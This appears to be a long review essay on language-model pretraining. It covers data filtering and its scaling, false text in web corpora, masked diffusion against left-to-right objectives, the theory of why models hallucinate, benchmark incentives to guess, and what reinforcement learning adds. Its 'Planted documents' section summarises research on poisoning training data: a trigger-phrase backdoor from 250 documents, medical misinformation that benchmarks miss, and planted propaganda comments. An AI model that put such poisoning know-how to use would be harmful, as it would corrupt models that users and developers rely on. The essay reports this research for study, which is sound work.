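Larger models need fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model never catches up on the largest pool. The team extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter in one estimate and four passes through the data in the other. Both estimates put the crossing point near 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOPs the team cites for the largest known training runs, and ten times the level it cites as a forecast for 2030.

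This projection is very rough because it extends the pool size by a factor of 24,000 and the compute by a factor of around a billion. The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it seems, because both use the same measured crossing points and they imply very different models. At 10^30 FLOPs, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on 42 passes through the crawl, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters.

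Extending the formula in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* puts the end of filtering much earlier. The share of text to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, less than the largest runs already use. However, the paper warns that the formula may not hold at such extremes, and the 100% refers to a crawl that has already had some filtering.

A simpler calculation suggests that most developers should keep filtering for now. If RefinedWeb's rules keep 13% of the full crawl, about 31 trillion tokens remain. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so a run of that size wouldn't get through the filtered text once.

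### Limits of the experiments

Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that repeated text harms mixtures of experts more than dense models. With 80 million parameters in use per token, repeating the data eight times did little harm to dense models, while mixtures of experts began to get worse at four repetitions and fell behind dense models at 32. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the harm.

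Repeating text could hurt either side of the comparison, since a strict filter forces a developer to repeat text, but the raw crawl may also need many passes before it outperforms the filtered text. Jha and colleagues found that one pass through unfiltered text beat 32 passes through strictly filtered text, and they think a filter of medium strictness would probably beat both.

Small random samples also contain few duplicates. The 10-billion-token pool is about 1/24,000 of the crawl, so if the crawl has 100 copies of a page and one is in the sample, the chance that the sample contains another is only about 0.4%. The full crawl contains many duplicates, and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) finds that repeated text within a corpus can waste training compute. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether developers could stop deduplicating.

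Loss also doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions or whether toxic pages affect its behaviour, and the team did no post-training. They gave all text equal weight throughout, whereas developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining. A developer who pretrained on everything might still need curated text for the later stages. The pool dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI-written text. Mohri and colleagues don't know whether the growing amount of such text on the web will do harm.

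### False text

Irrelevant text and false text pose different problems. A page of random letters doesn't teach a model a different answer to a question about France. But Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital. Spare capacity doesn't help if the true and false sentences begin in the same way, because the opening words don't show which kind of document the model is completing. The model might do better if false pages came from recognisable sources, as with the markers on useful biographies.

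The team gives a formula for when a filter helps. Suppose a model answers a question according to the most similar examples in its training data, and a share p of those examples give the right answer. Let r be the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right examples that it keeps. After filtering, the share of right answers is

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

A filter raises the share of right examples only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples than of the right ones. If 90% of the examples are right and a filter removes half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, the share rises to about 95%. But a strict filter that selects for style might keep 4% of the wrong examples and only 2% of the right ones, which would lower the share to about 82%.

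To see how common false text is, the team searched Common Crawl for keywords from MMLU exam questions and asked the language model GPT-5 mini to judge the matching pages. The table gives the average number of documents of each type.

| Subject | Support the right answer | Refute it | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
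| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least twelve to one, so even a perfect fact-checking filter would remove little. However, the team chose subjects with rare keywords, which makes relevant pages easier to find but probably favours topics that mostly experts write about. Topics that many non-experts also write about, such as vaccines or diets, would be a harder test.

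Larger models don't necessarily get better at rejecting false text. Krestnikov found a preference for truth over random mistakes at 86 million parameters but not at 26 million or below, although the measure somewhat understates how well small models do. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, increasing model size did not produce this preference.

### Planted documents

A low average rate of false text doesn't protect a model against text that someone plants deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For that model, the planted text made up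 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The formula for false text may explain why the amount of clean data made so little difference. If a trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, they are the only relevant examples, however large the corpus is. A corpus would contain many true statements about the capital of France, so teaching a model a false one would presumably take more documents. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. It is unclear whether the finding holds for more harmful behaviour or larger models.

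Standard benchmarks can also miss the effects of false training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks as models trained without the misinformation. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

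Later training can weaken the effect of planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines public comments planted to favour one of two named alternatives. When these comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, a 65-million-parameter model chose the favoured alternative 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, about 40% of this shift remained in the 65-million-parameter model, and less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

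A quality filter may miss such documents, because a classifier that scores writing quality can rate a well-written falsehood highly.

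## What the pretraining objective adds and the errors it causes

Researchers who study filtering change the training text but keep the objective, which is nearly always next-token prediction. Others have trained models on the same text with different objectives to see whether a model can learn more from a limited supply of text. Researchers have also studied how next-token prediction can lead a model to state falsehoods even if every sentence in its corpus is true.

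### Masked diffusion

The main alternative to predicting text from left to right is masked diffusion. Take the phrase "So long and thanks for all". A left-to-right model predicts "long" from "So", then "and" from "So long", and so on, and it makes the same predictions every time it trains on the phrase. A masked diffusion model trains in these steps:

1. Draw a masking rate, r, at random between 0 and 1.
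2. Replace each token with a blank with probability r. At r = 0.5, the phrase might become "So ___ and ___ for ___".
3. Predict the missing tokens from all the visible ones, on both sides of each blank.
4. Add up the losses on the blanks and divide by r, which stops copies with few blanks from counting for less.
5. Adjust the parameters, and draw a new rate and new blanks the next time the phrase comes up.

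There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to blank out words in a six-word phrase, so repeated training on it keeps producing new exercises. A model trained this way writes by starting with a row of blanks, filling them in, blanking out some of its guesses again, and repeating until the text is complete.

A model trained with masked diffusion learns less from each pass over the text than one trained left to right, because only the masked tokens contribute to the loss. Earlier studies found that masked diffusion needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss when models were trained on each piece of text once.

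### Where the curves cross

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, instead repeated the same text for up to 800 passes. They trained 100 left-to-right ("autoregressive") models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of C4. After one pass through 100 million tokens, the left-to-right model had a much lower loss (7.07) than the diffusion model (10.65). The lowest left-to-right loss, 3.71, came after 50 passes. With further training, these models began to overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. The lowest diffusion loss, 3.55, came after 500 passes, with no sign of overfitting.

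To measure the value of repeated text, they fitted a formula from earlier work:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of passes through them, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as those passes. A higher R means that repeated text loses its value more slowly. R was about 31 for left-to-right models and 494 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 passes through a text are about as useful to a left-to-right model as one pass through 31 times as much fresh text. For a diffusion model, the figure is about 91 times as much.

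By one estimate, the compute diffusion models need to catch up with autoregressive models grows roughly with the square of the number of unique tokens (U^2.174).

| Unique tokens | Compute at which diffusion catches up |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 × 10^19 FLOPs |
| 10 billion | 1 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| 3.8 trillion, the size of the *DataComp-LM* dataset | 4 × 10^29 FLOPs |

The last figure is over 800 times the compute that Mohri and colleagues cite for the largest known training runs. It is extrapolated from datasets of at most 100 million tokens, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

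In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a total of 96 billion tokens, varying the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. Diffusion overtook left-to-right training when the data had no more than about 1.5 billion unique tokens. With more unique tokens, training ended before diffusion caught up. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion took the lead earlier in training when the models were larger, and later when the text was better.

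In a larger test, the team trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 passes. The diffusion model overtook the other on coding benchmarks. The whole run took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, around 70 times less than the table's crossing point for that much text. The formula predicts loss on web text, not coding scores, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on its larger figures.

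Benchmark scores can also improve while loss gets worse. Ni and colleagues found that left-to-right models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their loss on new text had started to rise. The models had become overconfident, which raises the loss, but the gap between right and wrong options was still growing.

Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as a left-to-right model to reach its full potential. The extra compute could be worthwhile for clinical records or a language with little written text, where developers can't easily collect more data. It is much less worthwhile for English web text, which most developers don't yet need to repeat in training.

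### Whether random gaps explain the gain

A diffusion model predicts words in any order and trains on text with random gaps. The gaps alone might help by making the text harder to memorise, and a left-to-right model can train on text with gaps too.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* with 0.6-billion-parameter models trained for 120 passes on 3 billion tokens. One model still predicted the next token from text with random gaps, a method they call "token dropout". Others used dropout inside the network or stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update.

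| Training method | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 46.8% |
| Left-to-right with random gaps in the text | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
| Left-to-right with stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Left-to-right with 10% dropout in the network | 51.3% |

The gaps account for nearly all of diffusion's gain here, and two standard ways of preventing overfitting did better still.

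The two earlier teams had tried similar remedies and reached the opposite conclusion. Ni and colleagues found that gaps and dropout helped left-to-right models, but that diffusion models still did better. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from gaps, but when they trained a left-to-right model on 16 different word orders, its loss came close to a diffusion model's. They concluded that the variety of orders made the difference.

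In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison, in which they tuned the left-to-right model's learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data together. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens.

| | Left-to-right loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
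| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the models in the second row are about equal. Results for two other model sizes were similar. Most of diffusion's advantage in the 2025 loss comparisons therefore seems to have arisen because the left-to-right models had too little protection against overfitting.

Random gaps still helped when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained left-to-right models on each text twice, once intact and once with gaps, and added the two losses. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though it requires an extra pass through the model at each step. The gain is much smaller than the threefold one that Ni and colleagues reported against a less carefully tuned baseline.

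### Training on both objectives

A developer doesn't have to choose one objective. Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, trained 50 models on weighted sums of the two losses:

α × left-to-right loss + (1 − α) × diffusion loss

Each model had 470 million parameters and trained on a dataset repeated up to 128 times, for a total of 32 billion tokens. The table shows average left-to-right performance on nine tasks, where 0 is the level of random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

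| Passes through the text | Best α | Both objectives | Left-to-right only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 |

When the data is repeated only a few times, adding the diffusion objective hardly changes left-to-right performance, but it makes the model better at filling gaps in text than models trained only on diffusion. For more than 32 passes over the data, Samuel and Charpentier recommend giving the left-to-right objective about 16 passes and diffusion the rest, so α = 1/8 for 128 passes. However, they used a weight decay of 0.1, which Xu and colleagues found too weak, so better tuning might have closed part of the gap in the last row.

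The objective can also affect style. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one small model of each type on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. Of 1,000 stories by the left-to-right model, 99.8% began with the same word. The diffusion model's stories were more varied (93.4% of their five-word openings were unique) but contained occasional grammatical mistakes.

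### Errors from error-free text

A pretraining objective cannot supply a fact that is missing from the training text, but it influences what the model writes instead. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

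The example is a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood. It comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to such errors even when the corpus contains none. They do this by showing that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set a test in which half the statements come from the corpus, which is all true, and half are random errors. A language model can take the test if one counts a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

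error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement written by the model is false. The misjudgement rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong, which is a half for random guessing. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the corpus that those statements make up.

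The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate the statement. If it rejects true statements that make up much of the corpus, and δ is small, it must give rejected statements as a whole a similar total probability. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest goes to false statements.

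Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, and 1/365 is below 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It misjudges only the true date, which makes up half the test, so its misjudgement rate is 50%. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

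A model can also fail the test even when the data are sufficient. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly found one. Models read tokens instead of letters, so counting letters is difficult unless they spell out the word first.

### Birthdays that appear only once

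For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues give a simpler bound. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

An estimate devised by Alan Turing helps explain why models state false birthdays. If one in five statements about birthdays in a very large corpus concerns a person mentioned only once, about one in five further statements will concern someone missing from the corpus. A model can memorise a birthday it has seen once, but it has no data on the missing people. Text that mentions someone's birthday usually gives a date, so a model that imitates the corpus also gives dates for the missing people, and nearly all of these are wrong.

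The exact bound subtracts corrections from the 20%, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

### Calibration and other premises

The theorem depends on δ, the model's calibration error, being small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Here, a language model is calibrated if the statements it accepts are as common in its output as in the corpus. A model can meet this condition without learning much, as the one that gave every date the same probability did.

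The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose the accepted statements make up 40% of the corpus but the model gives them a total probability of 30%. Raising all their probabilities by the same small factor would lower the loss, so the model has not yet reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss under this rescaling. They also reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

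A model can therefore avoid these errors by not imitating the corpus. A program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and otherwise writes "I don't know", never hallucinates, but it would predict text very poorly. The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained and does not show that every language model must hallucinate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound. They used facts about films to train very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to 50%. The share of false statements could stay below the share of one-time facts because calibration also got worse.

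Next, they deliberately made models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. False statements fell by about 40% in free writing, where the model could write about the people it had learned best, but its accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. In two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The experiments support the theory that calibration matters, but they don't show that repetition reliably reduces hallucination.

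The other premises limit how widely the bound applies. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the main inequality guarantees no minimum error rate, though Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. The 20% figure also assumes that the missing facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are, whereas a model can often guess someone's native language from their place of birth. *Innovation* (2026) examines the 2024 version of the theorem, which assumes that all unseen statements are equally or almost equally likely to be true. Without a further assumption about probabilities, that version guarantees no minimum error rate once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

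When a model gives a wrong birthday, missing data and the pretraining objective are both causes. The model can't give the right date because that date was missing from its training data. It gives a wrong date rather than "I don't know" because the objective rewards matching the corpus, and writers seldom mention a birthday only to say that they don't know it.

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute confident hallucinations to poor calibration. This seems to contradict the theorem only because they define calibration differently from Kalai and colleagues. Their definition compares a model's confidence about facts with how often it is right, while Kalai and colleagues' definition compares its output with the corpus. A model that says "I don't know" about obscure birthdays can be well calibrated by the first definition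 and badly calibrated by the second.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

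"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a required level of confidence, t, in the test instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. For the remaining 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 4 right.

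| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% confidence threshold, but its own formula gives 3. It recommends adding such scoring rules to existing benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the famous ones reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when a search finds nothing.

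This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much guessing the benchmarks cause. Developers also want products that customers can trust, which gives them a reason to train models to abstain even when benchmarks reward guessing. Measuring the effect would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

### Guessing by leading models

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The company's current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In the table of results, the first figure comes from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026)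 and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can also have a high rate but give few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, then it answers about 12% of all the questions wrongly, which is 57% of those it fails to answer correctly.

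We can't tell from these figures how much of the guessing comes from the pretraining objective. The models also differ in data, size and post-training, and the companies don't publish enough detail to separate the effects. If all four began with next-token prediction, as they probably did, that objective can't explain why one rate is 15 times another. The effort setting alone seems to affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, presumably with the same pretraining.

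## What reinforcement learning adds beyond the pretraining data

Next-token prediction trains a model to match its corpus, including the mistakes. Reinforcement learning can instead train it to give correct answers, as long as something outside the model can check them. Developers now use it widely to train models for mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it gained in pretraining.

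### Training with a verifier

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program does the checking. It compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Training on a question has these steps:

1. The model writes several attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. Random sampling makes the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
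3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 and the wrong ones score −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make attempts with positive scores more probable and attempts with negative scores less probable.
5. The adjusted model makes the next attempts.

This is a simplified version of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. The pretraining corpus may contain the question, and sometimes the answer, but it can't contain judgments of solutions the model has just written, so the pipeline takes in information from outside the corpus.

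Each verdict adds little information. If an attempt has a probability p of being right, the verdict carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits for someone who can't work out the answer in advance. That is one bit if p is 50%, 0.08 bits if p is 1%, and nothing if success or failure is certain. Similarly, in the steps above, if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the average, so every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

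### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the average share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

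| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6% | 36% | 72% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, while lowering its pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. This happens when the trained model can no longer solve some problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k with a large k to tell new abilities from better use of old ones. If training only makes a model reach its existing solutions more often, pass@1 rises but pass@256 does not. A high pass@256 isn't much use to someone who can't check which of the 256 answers is right.

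### Whether training only sharpens old abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in real models. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training questions solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

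A base model could already solve nearly all the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, that it solved after reinforcement learning. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability. Six reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results, and raising the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 helped only slightly.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the team read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model solved 25 problems less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. Guessing is an even less likely explanation in programming, where code has to pass every test.

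Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning does not. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's ways of reasoning came from.

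The conclusion also depends on how many attempts the model gets. As the team acknowledges, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the solution about 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice the ability to complete the full solution is new.

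Other researchers have reported similar gains. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to combine functions in ways that the base model could not handle. Liu and colleagues found large gains on artificial reasoning problems that their base models did badly on. Such problems are rare in pretraining text, unlike the standard mathematics and programming problems that Yue and colleagues mostly used.

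### An experiment with a known corpus

Nobody knows exactly which skills a commercial model learned from its pretraining data, so it is hard to say what later training added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all the data. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams of linked quantities, such as the numbers of different animals in several zoos. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same arithmetic can appear in another setting, such as a school.

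The team pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems from a chosen range of difficulty. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

| Operations in the test problem | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
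|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | close to 100% | none, whatever the training problems |
| 11–14 | above zero | rises after training on problems with 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | close to zero | rises after training on problems with 11–14 operations |

The gains in pass@128 reached 42%, but only when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, at the model's "edge of competence". Training on much harder problems did not produce these gains, presumably because nearly every attempt failed and there was nothing to reward. On the easiest test problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore argue that both sides of the dispute are right about the problems they studied. They recommend training on problems that a model fails at first but can solve within many attempts, and choosing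 harder ones as it improves.

They also tested whether a model can carry a skill into a new setting. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but only problems with two operations in the other. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every level of difficulty. When the rarer setting made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skills there. At 1%, it improved greatly even on problems with 20 operations, and gains in pass@128 reached 60%. Many of its correct solutions to harder problems were structured differently from those in the common setting, so it was not just repeating old solutions with new nouns.

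One percent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the amount matters. The models were also tiny and trained only on word problems, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how much text about a subject such as contract law a commercial model needs. The more general finding, that reinforcement learning builds on skills the model already has in some form, seems more likely to apply to commercial models.

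### Reasoning data before reinforcement learning

The same team divided a fixed compute budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training, here next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. By their formula, six reinforcement learning attempts at one question use as much compute as ordinary training on about 20,000 tokens. Using both methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a share of 80% improved results on the hardest problems.

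Developers can also add worked reasoning much earlier, during pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. They trained one only on general text, including some mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the text consisted of questions with worked answers. They then fine-tuned all four on reasoning examples before applying reinforcement learning.

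Models that had worked answers in their pretraining data started ahead, and their lead grew with each later stage, reaching 19% on expert-level benchmarks. The other models did not catch up even with more fine-tuning. Variety mattered most in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning. Adding more fine-tuning examples of mixed quality lowered mathematics scores by 5% on average. Some carefully chosen examples made little difference right after pretraining but added an extra 4% after fine-tuning.

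The early start may not explain the whole lead, because pretraining also supplied more reasoning text than fine-tuning did. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of it, while the usual fine-tuning set had 4.8 million examples of at most about 32,000 tokens each, or at most about 154 billion tokens in total. Still, the results are evidence against crediting reinforcement learning with everything a model gains during that stage, since the size of the gain depends on the data the model was trained on earlier.

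### Right answers without sound reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess or a shortcut. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether such training makes a model's written reasoning more useful. They used two measures:

- Causal importance: they cut the reasoning short at different points, made the model answer, and measured how much its probability for the final answer changed. If it hardly changed, the model had settled on its answer before reasoning.
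- Sufficiency: they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work it out, with and without the original question. If both responses agreed, the reasoning was clear enough to stand alone.

In one study, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. In matrix puzzles, for example, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

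On many of the tasks where the reasoning had become unimportant, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. Perhaps these puzzles don't require written reasoning, in which case the finding may not apply to long mathematical problems. Still, higher accuracy is not evidence of better reasoning. The team found two remedies: fine-tuning the model on a few good solutions before reinforcement learning, and rewarding causal importance and sufficiency directly, which kept accuracy as high as before.

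Another solution is to check the steps. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could do this automatically because they had generated the problems themselves. When they rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5%. Few real problems come with a list of correct steps, but formal mathematics doesn't need one, because a computer can check every step of any proof.

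### The proofs of late 2026

The strongest evidence that a model can go beyond its training texts comes from mathematical proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from one well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

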